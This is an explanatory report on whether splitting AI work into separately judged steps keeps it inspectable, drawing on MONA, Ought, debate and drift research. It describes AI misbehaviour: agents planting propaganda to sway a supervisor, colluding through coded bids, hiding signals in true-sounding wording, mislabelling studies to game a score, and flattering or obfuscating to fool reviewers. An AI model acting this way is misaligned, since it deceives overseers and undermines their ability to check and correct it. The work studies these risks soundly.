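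People are easier to influence than code. Ngo imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels and receives approval after each paragraph. It plans a novel that contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, and a good prediction includes the propaganda. Predicting it slightly persuades the supervisor, who then gives the paragraph a little more approval and so reinforces the planning that produced it. If the supervisor's predictions are too vague to be persuasive, they are also too vague to reward plans that depend on detail. To train an agent to build rockets, the supervisor would need to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the design requires. Ngo thinks engineering generally tolerates less imprecision than persuasion.

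Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo that myopic training needn't produce a model that thinks myopically. He defended myopic training instead because small errors in a reward function can create an incentive for catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that learned to go round in circles, which a person judging each action wouldn't have approved. He and Ngo traced most of their disagreement to whether people can approve an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thinks people mostly go by habits and heuristics, and that with methods like iterated amplification the overseer can stay more capable than the agent.

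How far Ngo's objection applies to a factored pipeline depends on the subtask. A reviewer who checks whether a paper reports a randomised trial doesn't have to predict anything, because the answer is in the paper. Propaganda planned for the final summary can't influence her, because she never imagines the summary. A reviewer who grades the component that divides up the question has to imagine the rest of the work, as a MONA overseer does. The objection is therefore strongest against approval of long plans and weakest against the small, self-contained judgements that Ought had in mind. How much of it a pipeline avoids depends on how much of its work divides into such judgements, which is the subject of premise 1. Ngo also excludes agents trained only to produce text from the objection.

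### Aims that outlast a step

Even if the incentives are exactly as Theorem 3.1 describes, a component might acquire aims that extend beyond its current output as a by-product of learning to score well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's scheme prevents training from rewarding small acts of power-seeking that nobody notices. He is more worried about a model that has never sought power and then makes a first, decisive move.

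Auditors' beliefs about the future shape their verdicts, so Byrnes reasons that a model that predicts verdicts well will also form expectations about the future. Those expectations will correlate somewhat with the training signal, and he thinks the model will probably come to want some of the future results for their own sake. He concedes that training would penalize the model if it ever gave up approval now for something later. But a model that wants the project to succeed will usually propose steps that auditors like, so training reinforces the longer-term aim too. That aim conflicts with approval only in unfamiliar situations, where a capable, foresighted model might succeed on its first attempt, before training could correct it. Byrnes also expects a "finders keepers" effect, in which the first set of values that fits the reward history tends to persist, even if others would fit equally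 well.

This worry applies only if the model does substantial hidden reasoning within each step, because that is where it would practise planning, inventing strategies and modelling the auditors. Byrnes also assumes that future AI will use reinforcement learning that resembles learning in the human brain, and he warns that his conclusions might not carry over to language models.

Karnofsky replies that goal misgeneralization could still cause trouble, but that this is "noticeably less likely" than trouble from training that reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. The comparison is plausible, since outcome-based training can reinforce bad aims directly and can still produce them through misgeneralization. But it doesn't fully restore premise 2, which holds if a "trained reason" means something that would raise the component's score but may fail if it means an aim that training leaves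 behind in the model.

The type of judgement also matters. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model towards long-term goals makes it more likely to develop aims that extend beyond the training episode. He includes both long episodes and short ones "aimed at inducing long-term optimization". MONA's approval seems to fit that description, because the overseer rewards actions for their expected long-run usefulness, but marking a classification of a single paper doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments can't settle whether MONA's approval encourages such aims, since they tested whether training produced particular reward hacks in small environments and didn't look for hidden aims that might appear in new situations.

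### Reading the outputs

Premise 3 concerns what people learn by reading the printed steps. Byrnes gives the example of a model asked to find a cheaper way to make lidar, the laser sensors used in some cars. It thinks for a while and prints that the first step is to list the technical approaches and their costs. It thinks again and prints that it will begin by searching papers and patents. A reader naturally assumes that while the model thinks, it is doing what it last announced, but nothing printed shows how it arrived at each step. Byrnes's "shell game" remark was about this gap. He complained that the developers have a plan for training the model but only a hope that the printed steps are the whole process.

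The usual argument is that small steps keep a pipeline inspectable and bounded. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that people can better understand what each component is doing when there is less black-box compute and less uninterpretable intermediate state. They see the greatest risk where a model can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow, and a component with little memory and computation can hide less. Byrnes is open to this argument. He finds an hour of reasoning with a giant scratchpad and a stored copy of the web more worrying than one pass through GPT-4, and that more worrying than one pass through GPT-2, though he doesn't know at what point he would stop worrying. He also doubts that a system can do much useful work if its hidden computation is too slight to plan anything dangerous.

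When steps are small, a person can redo them, even though the hidden computation remains unreadable. A reviewer can open the paper to see whether a trial was randomised, and if the component's answer is right, how the network reached it matters much less. The fixed rule that discards studies then fully explains why a given study is missing from the review.

The synthesizing component is harder to check. It reads the surviving studies, but its underlying language model also learned a lot about iron supplements in its original training, and its conclusion may come from that training even when the summary fits the studies. A reviewer who checks only the fit won't notice. Premise 3 must therefore also require each component to use its inputs in the way its role implies. People can test this by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as it should. Farquhar and colleagues needed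 such a test in the loan experiment because, after ordinary reinforcement learning, the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in the rewritten applications. They changed only the applicants' nationality and showed that the decisions depended on it.

### Good parts and bad wholes

Even if each step is easy to check, there may be too many steps. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, doubted that process-based systems get easier to reason about or debug as they grow. If he knew what outcome a machine learning system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he thought he could predict its behaviour and failures much better than those of an equally capable human-written program with thousands of lines of code. Both can fail on adversarial inputs, but he expected these to be easier to generate automatically for the learned system, and so easier to guard against. He therefore thought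 it plausible that people should use their limited supervision to specify the outcome better.

Vendrov's comparison favours the learned system because it assumes a known outcome and a familiar environment. Another commenter pointed out that a system optimized only on a metric, with no insight into how it gets its results, may not behave as desired when conditions change. Some questions, such as whether iron supplements will help a particular reader, may have no good outcome measure. Where a good measure does exist, Vendrov is right that being able to read 123 outputs is different from being able to predict what the pipeline will do next.

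An error in an early call can matter more than several errors in later ones. If each of the review's 120 judging calls has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a review contains 2.4 wrong judgements on average, and only about 9% of reviews contain none. But these mistakes are scattered over forty papers, and most reviews will still be sound. If the clarifying component misreads a question about fatigue as one about anaemia, however, all 122 other calls work from the wrong question. Each can do its own job perfectly, and reviewers who judge each output against its input will mark all 122 correct. Only the reviewer of the clarifying call could catch the mistake.

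A participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay made the same distinction for Christiano's iterated amplification. Its idealised limit is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question by consulting others, who can consult others in the same way, without end. If one trusts HCH, a model trained to imitate it can make independent errors on separate questions without much harm. But an error that travels up the tree of consultations, such as a wrong conclusion about what people value, can distort many answers above it. The participant considered such errors bad in the same way as those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

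Errors don't have to add up to a purpose, and Turner thought they probably wouldn't. For a locally approved agent to become dangerous, many more or less independent approval judgements would have to combine into a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't independent, because one supervisor makes all of them with the same goal in mind. If the supervisor approves whatever seems to serve that goal, the approvals can favour gaining power at each step. Turner's assumption of independence fits better when different reviewers answer narrow questions than when a single overseer asks whether each action helps the project.

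The dispute continued in 2021, in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub). Hubinger thought HCH was probably not dangerous but also probably not capable enough, so developers would need a more powerful objective that is still myopic. One commenter asked whether any such objective exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that power and long-range reasoning go together at a deep level. On that view, training a system to imitate a dangerous process instead of running it adds a layer without removing the danger. If Yudkowsky is right, a pipeline that can carry out long plans contains long-range reasoning somewhere, either in one component or in how the components fit together, and judging the components separately may not reveal it.

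Farquhar and colleagues tried to test one version of the problem, in which separate agents learn to collude. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a price limit for each auction, earned the difference between its limit and the price it paid, and had the higher limit in exactly half of them. In some variations they could also talk. Under MONA, where they learned from one auction at a time, both bid up to their limits, as the researchers had predicted. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers expected them to take turns winning for a penny. Some agents did try to coordinate by announcing their limits, hinting that they wouldn't push hard, or encoding the limit in the opening bid, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose when they did so, but they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute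 this to the learning set-up, which had long episodes and updates from several agents at once. Because collusion never took hold without MONA, the experiment couldn't show whether myopic training prevents it.

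## Can long tasks be split into subtasks that can be judged separately?

The iron-supplement review divides easily because whether a trial was randomised doesn't depend on what the other thirty-nine papers found. Premise 1 requires many other tasks to divide in the same way, so that someone can do each piece without knowing the rest and a reviewer can tell a good piece from a bad one. Researchers tested this first with people, then with language models that were weak by today's standards.

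### People who each saw one step

Ought began in 2018 by having people solve problems in pieces. During 2019 it switched to the narrower question of whether people could check an expert's work in pieces. By October, more than 60 participants were contributing over 150 hours a week in total. According to Owain Evans, one of the researchers, the goal was to learn whether iterated amplification and debate were viable. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner.

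*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. At least four people judged every step, and if their combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

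| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Calling every claim false would have been right about half the time, so the evidence helped. But Ought couldn't show that the deeper trees did better than the shallow ones. The researchers also picked the settings in the table after seeing the data. With two other settings for the deeper trees, accuracy was 59% and 55%.

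In every row, the judges rejected most of the true claims. For the deeper trees, this is partly because a claim counts as false when any step fails. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, an argument with four sound steps is accepted 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

The false claims that got through are more worrying for premise 1. Under one setting there were nine, and in eight of them the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that he was excited because of its politics, and in fact he was excited because of its artistic take on history.

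In another case, the expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review's references to "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would see that the people in the film were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the second expert could reply only with a quotation of about 200 characters.

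Ought's own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments and designed them to suit small trees, and the judges disagreed widely. The experiment therefore shows that people can sometimes catch a bad argument one step at a time when the text takes a few minutes to read.

### A book summarised from the bottom up

OpenAI trained a model this way at a much larger scale. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a fixed rule to cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages. For context, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level.

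People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of summaries the model had written. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. They treated each summary as a separate training episode and wrote that "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree". People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. By the definitions in this report, this is process-based training of a factored pipeline.

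The researchers tested it on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model averaged well below the human level, though just over 5% of its summaries scored 6, as some human summaries did. Its summaries often read like a list of events. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the output of any single subtask, because errors from every level ended up in them.

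In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model summarizing the passage saw nothing else and reported a marriage proposal. The model that writes the next-level summary doesn't see the passage, so it can't correct the mistake. If it repeats the mistake, a reviewer who compares its output with its input should mark the summary as accurate. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let reviewers check the book, but their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at once.

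They also compared training on the whole tree with training on only its first branch, which consists of one group of passages and the summary above them. The two did about equally well, but the last large model they trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They couldn't explain this and didn't rule out a bug. People may have agreed less about which summary was better when the text being summarized was itself an incoherent summary, which would make the feedback noisier towards the top of the tree. The best model trained on the whole tree may also have traded some quality on the passages for better summaries higher up. The same weights did every subtask, so training on one could make the model worse at another even though no reward passed between them.

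Splitting a text may lose some information. If resentment between two characters builds through dozens of small details, each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the theme is missing from the final summary. The researchers left open which tasks can be divided, and suggested that a model might learn to choose the divisions itself.

### Finding and repairing the step that failed

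A developer who can read the intermediate outputs might be able to fix a bad division of a task. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tried this at Ought on questions about scientific papers. They ran a simple pipeline on papers for which the answers were already known, traced each wrong answer to the step that caused it, changed that step, and ran the pipeline again.

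One component of the pipeline picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and the other answered the question from that paragraph. When asked whether a trial used a placebo, the pipeline was right 71% of the time. All 14 errors were on trials that used a placebo, and in each the first component had missed the best passage. The team's replacement had a model answer the question for every paragraph and then combined the answers. It also identified the groups in each trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group, which is how the researchers themselves answered the question. Accuracy rose to 98%.

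| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? (48 papers) | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo (20 papers) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? (135 answers) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (100) | 38% | 69% |

The intermediate outputs showed that nearly all of the gain on the placebo question came from the paragraph-by-paragraph answers. The part modelled on human reasoning contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it then generated doubts about whether the participants had been fooled. The final score alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect this. A search for words like "placebo" also scored 94% on that question, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

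To see how much better passage selection could help on the question about sticking to the treatment, the researchers gave the original answering component the right passages. It still scored only 77%. They also cite Press and colleagues, who found that when a language model answered every part of a question correctly, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time.

Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer, so they knew which runs to investigate. Their results are therefore good evidence that people can locate a fault once they know there is one. A reviewer training a pipeline on process has to judge the steps without knowing whether any of them is faulty.

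### Models that divide up their own work

Since 2025, researchers have let models decide how to split a task. Zhang and colleagues introduced recursive language models, in which a long document stays outside the model's input. The model writes code to look through the document, reads fragments of it, and calls further copies of a model on subquestions. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each copy solves its subproblem in its own context and returns only the answer. Each call closely resembles one of Ought's workspaces, except that a model rather than a person decides how to split the work.

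*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that on OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long texts, the recursive model still did well on texts of a million tokens (word fragments), while models that read the whole text at once had become much worse by that length. The approach therefore handles texts hundreds of times longer than OpenAI's 2021 models could read at once.

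Deeper splitting hasn't brought the same gains. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reran the method with two openly available models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex questions, but a second level, in which the copies could call their own copies, lowered it. On simple look-up tasks, using the method at all lowered accuracy. In one comparison, running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

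These tests score final answers, and nobody had to judge the subtasks. They are good evidence that models can work on a long text in pieces, but premise 1 also requires that the pieces can be judged separately. A log can keep every copy's full context, so a reviewer could read far more than the calling model did. Whether this would help the reviewer tell which answers to trust depends on the kind of argument the pieces form.

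### When nobody can find the faulty step

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument for a wrong answer in which every step looked reasonable. The opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

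Formal logic gives a clean example. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $F$. The debater picks an unrelated statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, and then asserts two things:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together, $A$ and "if $A$ then $F$" imply $F$, so nobody can object to how the debater split the claim. But because $F$ is false, one of the two statements must be false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, and if $A$ is false, the first is. (In logic, "if $A$ then $F$" counts as true whenever $A$ is false.) The debater can then defend each statement in the same way with a new unsettled statement. Every round doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one of them false. After $k$ rounds, a randomly chosen statement is false with probability $2^{-k}$. After ten rounds, the judge has 1,024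 statements, one of them false, and checking 50 at random finds it about 5% of the time.

The honest debater can truthfully say "there is a mistake in here somewhere", but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way for the judge to tell the two cases apart. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps do.

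A pipeline trained on process can have the same problem. The reviewer of the splitting component sees a valid split. Other reviewers correctly pass 1,023 of the 1,024 statements, and whoever gets the false one can't tell that it is false. No component is rewarded for getting $F$ accepted, so there is less reason to build such an argument on purpose than there is in a debate. But a splitting component could produce one by accident if it split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. As Barnes pointed out about iterated amplification, the wrong result would look just like a right one until somebody expanded the whole tree.

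Visiting every endpoint of a tree of subquestions takes $q^d$ checks, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), where $d$ is the tree's depth and $q$ is the number of parts each question splits into. With four parts and six levels, one answer takes 4,096 checks. An AI system may know a much shorter route to its conclusion, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be too long even for the AI to write out. Debate was appealing because the two sides would steer the judge down one path to the disputed point. Obfuscation defeats this because, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater can use "a computationally efficient strategy" that leaves the honest one with an intractable problem.

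*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate so that one system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and, roughly speaking, is rewarded only if it can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't tell which way the estimate is wrong. The estimator therefore needs only to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, even if it can't locate the flaw. The paper proves that the estimator can do this with computing power comparable to the prover's.

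The proof that an honest prover can win also assumes stability, which means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lists stability as a condition of the result too. Conclusions with plenty of independent evidence are stable, and the iron review's conclusion probably is, since one misjudged study in forty rarely changes the summary. A long chain of reasoning usually isn't stable. In a proof with 1,024 independent steps, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all of them hold from 100% to 36%.

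Without stability, the protocol still discourages lying but may fail to reward a true answer. Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that the result should change many people's minds about whether obfuscation threatens methods based on recursive splitting. She also didn't think it solved her original examples. Nobody yet knows how many practical questions have stable arguments.

### The auditor and the aircraft bolt

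While the judge in the logic example can't tell that one statement is false, Steven Byrnes describes an auditor who can't tell that a step is useful. He imagines an AI system partway through designing an aircraft under Karnofsky's scheme, which rewards each proposed step for how good it looks before anyone carries it out. The AI proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel.

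The question in the email may be the right one to ask, since weeks of work on the wing may have shown that a particular joint depends on the answer. But the auditor didn't do that work, and thousands of other emails to suppliers would also sound sensible. Byrnes requires the audit to be able to pick this email out of 1,000 or even 1,000,000 similar proposals. Approving it as reasonable isn't enough, because the training doesn't reward the system for whether the aircraft flies. If the auditor gives all 1,000 emails the same mark, training doesn't favor the useful one. If she slightly prefers emails that sound thorough, training moves the system towards those.

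Byrnes assumes that the system gets its direction mainly from this kind of reward. But a language model already has habits from imitating engineers, and an auditor who can't rank the emails would leave many of those habits unchanged. She would still have trouble training the model to outperform those engineers.

Ought deals with missing context by writing it down, so the email comes with a note about the joint. But somebody then has to check that the joint really depends on the tempering temperature, which may take another tree of subquestions. The marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* also shows how easily a component can leave out the detail that matters when it summarizes its work for another.

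His other example is a system trying to resolve its own uncertainty. While working on a laser sensor for cars, it reports that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a certain kind of pulse, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether she would be unsure in its place, but not whether the system is, since it may already know the answer from something it read. She can therefore reward purchases that seem likely to help a system in that position, but not specifically the ones that help this system. Byrnes considers this a serious handicap because he thinks figuring things out is central to getting anything done.

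### What a better audit costs

MONA's rules for approval allow better audits, which are a natural response to this problem. Byrnes accepts that thorough, AI-assisted audits reduce it, but he expects that in a useful audit, the auditor would come close to redoing much of the project.

In OpenAI's book summarization project, reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and writing the summary took at least another hour, together over 50 times as long as a single subtask. Judging subtasks instead made the training practical, but the saving came from judging only a sample of them, spread over many books. Reading one passage took about two and a half minutes, so reading all 200 passages needed to check a single book would take over eight hours, not much less than reading the book itself. Judging a sample is enough to train a model to do the subtasks well, but not to certify a particular summary.

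AI assistance reduces reading time but introduces the assistant's mistakes. The people who judged the higher-level book summaries already had a form of assistance, because they read model-written summaries instead of the text, and they agreed less when those summaries were incoherent. A recursive language model could now search the aircraft project's whole log for the reason the tempering temperature matters. If each search took 344.5 seconds, the slow figure in Wang's comparison, assisting with 100,000 judgements would take about 400 days of model time. That is roughly the number of judgements OpenAI collected for the books, and developers could spread the work over many machines. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust the search, which is itself a long task done in pieces.

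For the safety standard, an auditor could ask twenty fresh copies of the system the pulse question after they have read the same project log. If their answers vary widely, the system is probably unsure, and buying the standard makes sense. If they all agree, the system is probably sure, but copies of one model can share the same mistake, so the auditor may have to buy the standard to find out whether the answer is right.

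## How training on the final result changes subtask outputs

Premise 4 is that training on final results pushes subtask outputs away from their roles. Ought's essay briefly describes a developer who starts with a meaningful decomposition and then optimizes all of it for one global metric. This "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them in isolation. The essay doesn't explain how this happens, but we can see how from the equations for training on a final score.

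### How credit reaches an early output

Take a pipeline with two components. The first reads an input $x$ and writes a message $m$. The second reads only the message and writes an answer $y$, which the developers score with $R(x,y)$. The average score is

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_m p_1(m\mid x)\,V(x,m)\Big],\qquad V(x,m)=\sum_y p_2(y\mid m)\,R(x,y)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the components give to their outputs, and $V(x,m)$ is the average score that follows when the first component writes $m$. The policy gradient method strengthens each message in proportion to the score that followed it, so over many runs it favours the messages with the highest $V$. Whether a message is true affects $V$ only through the answer. If a false message leads the second component to a better-scoring answer, training makes it more likely.

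Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed a very small case. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, which pushes a button. Red earns the reward for a triangle and blue for a square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor obeys. Joint training changes $\theta_I$ in proportion to $\theta_E-\tfrac12$, and $\theta_E$ in proportion to $\theta_I-\tfrac12$. If the executor starts out obeying 70% of the time but the instructor sends the fitting message only 20% of the time, the executor learns to disobey before the instructor learns to be accurate. In the end the executor pushes blue when told "push red", and the pair still earns the reward every time. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings swap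 in this way whenever the two probabilities start out adding up to less than 1.

Language models start with a shared understanding of English, so a pipeline is unlikely to reverse a word's meaning. It can more easily lose distinctions that don't affect the score. The iron-supplement review keeps a study only if all three judgements of it are positive. Suppose the call on randomisation starts returning yes for every study, while the call on bias starts returning no for every study that isn't randomised. The review discards the same studies and gets the same score, but two of its three judgements no longer match their labels. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes this kind of compression in AI systems trained to cooperate, along with co-adaptation, in which sender and receiver adjust to each other during training.

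Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a related result for a single model that reasons in writing before it answers. If training rewards only a correct final answer, the written reasoning can move any distance from human language without lowering the reward. If the model instead imitates examples from a fixed source, that distance has a finite limit. They add that a reward can permit drift without causing it. The most direct cause is a false output that scores better than a true one.

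### A reporter that predicts the expert

Suppose a component, the reporter, reads 100 studies that each report a benefit from iron supplements, and labels each one "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy". The last stage is a fixed rule that answers yes to the study's claim if the label is "trustworthy" and no otherwise. The final score is the number of answers that match an expert's verdict. With invented numbers, the studies divide like this:

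| | Expert accepts the claim | Expert rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (60 studies) | 55 | 5 |
| Not trustworthy (40 studies) | 15 | 25 |

An honest reporter scores 80 because its labels match the expert's verdicts on the 55 trustworthy studies whose claims the expert accepts and the 25 untrustworthy studies whose claims the expert rejects. A reporter that can predict the expert scores 100 by writing "trustworthy" whenever it expects the expert to accept the claim, which makes the label a prediction of the expert's verdict. It mislabels 20 studies, calling 15 untrustworthy studies trustworthy and 5 trustworthy ones untrustworthy. Of the 70 studies it calls trustworthy, 21% are not.

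The reporter can raise its score without planning to deceive anyone, or even having a good model of the expert. Suppose 10 of the 15 untrustworthy studies whose claims the expert accepts appeared in famous journals, along with 2 of the 25 whose claims the expert rejects. A reporter that called every study in a famous journal trustworthy, but was otherwise honest, would gain 10 points and lose 2, for a score of 88. Training would strengthen that habit because it raises the score.

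A study's label can be false even when the expert is right. The expert may accept a claim from a badly run study because better trials elsewhere support it. The final answer is then correct, so the developers have no reason to call the result reward hacking. But a label that calls the study reliable will mislead anyone who reads the reports to find out which studies to rely on.

### Adding a check on the label

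Developers can keep the final score and also grade the label itself. Let the local check have weight $w$ and the final score weight $1-w$, and count each as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the check always passes a true label and catches a false one with probability $p$. For one of the 20 studies where the honest label and the expert disagree, the average rewards are

$$\text{true label: } w\qquad\qquad \text{false label: } w(1-p)+(1-w)$$

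The false label earns more when

$$1-w>wp,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad w<\frac{1}{1+p}$$

If the check catches every false label ($p=1$), a false label gets more reward than a true one when $w$ is below 1/2. If it catches half of them ($p=0.5$), the threshold rises to 2/3. If it catches none ($p=0$), both labels get full marks from the check, so the false label gets more reward at every $w$ below 1. At $w=1$ the final score has no weight, which makes the training process-based, and a false label can never get more reward than a true one. If $p$ is also 0, the two labels get the same reward, so training doesn't push toward either one.

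Some false labels are easier to catch than others, so a single value of $p$ can be misleading. At $w=0.6$, the reporter gains from misreporting only where $p$ is below about 0.67. Suppose the check catches 90% of false labels on 10 of the disputed studies and 50% on the other 10. The average of 70% is above the threshold, but the reporter still gains by mislabelling the 10 studies that are harder to check, so the mistakes that survive training are the ones the reviewers are worst at finding.

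Developers also can't use this formula to choose a weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for groups of language-model agents, found that the weights were set by hand in every mixed reward it covered. The survey also reports that frequent rewards for individual steps typically dominate a sparse final reward, so the model drifts towards whatever the step rewards favour. A developer who sets $w$ to 0.3 may therefore get training that behaves as if $w$ were higher, at least for a while. The higher effective weight protects the label only if the check is good.

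### Meaning, hidden information and reach

Training on the final score can have three effects, any of which can occur without the others. An output can have a false label or carry information that a reader doesn't notice, and an early component can gain an incentive to influence things far beyond its output.

A false label is the easiest change to detect, because a reviewer can compare it with the study. That comparison finds no error if the reporter hides information in accurate sentences. Suppose the reporter adds a sentence of explanation to each label, and the last stage is now a model that also trains on the final score. For a study whose claim the expert will accept, the reporter writes "The trial had 40 participants and lasted twelve weeks." For one whose claim the expert will reject, it writes "The trial had only 40 participants and lasted just twelve weeks." Both sentences are true,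 but the last stage can learn to answer from "only" and "just" and ignore the label. All 100 labels can then be accurate and get full marks on the local check, and the final score is still 100.

If a check sometimes catches false labels, changing the wording earns more reward than mislabelling, so a better check on the label can move the drift into the wording. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in their loan experiment, where the rewritten applications conveyed nationality through their tone.

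Longer reach is a change in a component's incentives, and it can occur even when every output is honest and has no hidden signal. If the expert reads the reports before reaching a verdict, the reporter can raise the score by changing the verdict instead of predicting it. It might explain its honest labels so persuasively that the expert agrees with 95 of them instead of 80. This is good if the explanations are sound, but training would reward equally effective flattery just as much. Longer reach makes the component less bounded even if a reader finds nothing wrong with its reports, whereas false labels and hidden information make the pipeline harder to inspect.

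### When drift should be weak

If the expert accepted the claims of exactly the 60 trustworthy studies, the honest reporter would score 100, and no false label would raise the score. The closer a role is to what the final score measures, the less a model can raise the score by departing from that role.

In related work, Sullivan and Koller propose that drift occurs mainly when a model has to learn new behaviour, and hardly at all when training only brings out what it can already do. They trained three small models on school-level maths problems, both by imitation and by reinforcement learning on final answers. To measure readability, they had other models guess each answer from part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question.

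The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain from reinforcement learning came from learning to stop after its answer. Its reasoning stayed about as readable as it was after imitation. The Llama and Gemma models had to learn more, and their reasoning became less readable than it was after imitation. Gemma learned less than Llama and also drifted less. This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen is the only model in the easy condition, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to how new the task was. Each model also wrote all of its own reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a pipeline whose components pass messages to each other.

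Training can't change the weights of a frozen component, so its behaviour on any given input stays the same. According to Zhang, the cheapest and most common set-up trains only the orchestrator, the model that divides up the work, and freezes the subagents that carry out the parts. The requests sent to the subagents can still drift. For example, the orchestrator might learn to ask a subagent whether an expert would accept a study instead of whether the study is trustworthy, though a person reading the log could see that change.

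Freezing only the last stage does much less. It rules out a private code that both sides have to learn, but in the reporter example the rule never changed and the reporter still reached 100 with false labels. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that the first reward hack needed little coordination between the two steps, and that a hack that depended on coordination came later in training.

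Brief training or a noisy signal also limits drift. Suppose the developers give the reporter one total score for all 100 studies, and each of the other 99 labels independently has an 80% chance of matching the expert's. Changing one label moves the total by one point, while chance variation in the others moves it by about 4. Averaging over about 16 runs reduces that noise to the size of the effect.

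Zhang calls this weakening of the signal over long runs credit diffusion, and discusses methods that estimate how much each message contributed to the final reward. Those methods would make training more efficient, but they would also reinforce mislabeling more precisely, because a false label that helped would get credit for its estimated contribution.

Developers can also penalise a component for departing from the original model. A common penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of output $y$, the best policy under this penalty is

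$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If the original model would mislabel one of the disputed studies 5% of the time, and mislabelling it earns 1 point instead of 0, training raises that rate to about 13% with $\beta=1$ and to 89% with $\beta=0.2$. A strong penalty (a large $\beta$) keeps most labels correct, but it also prevents useful changes.

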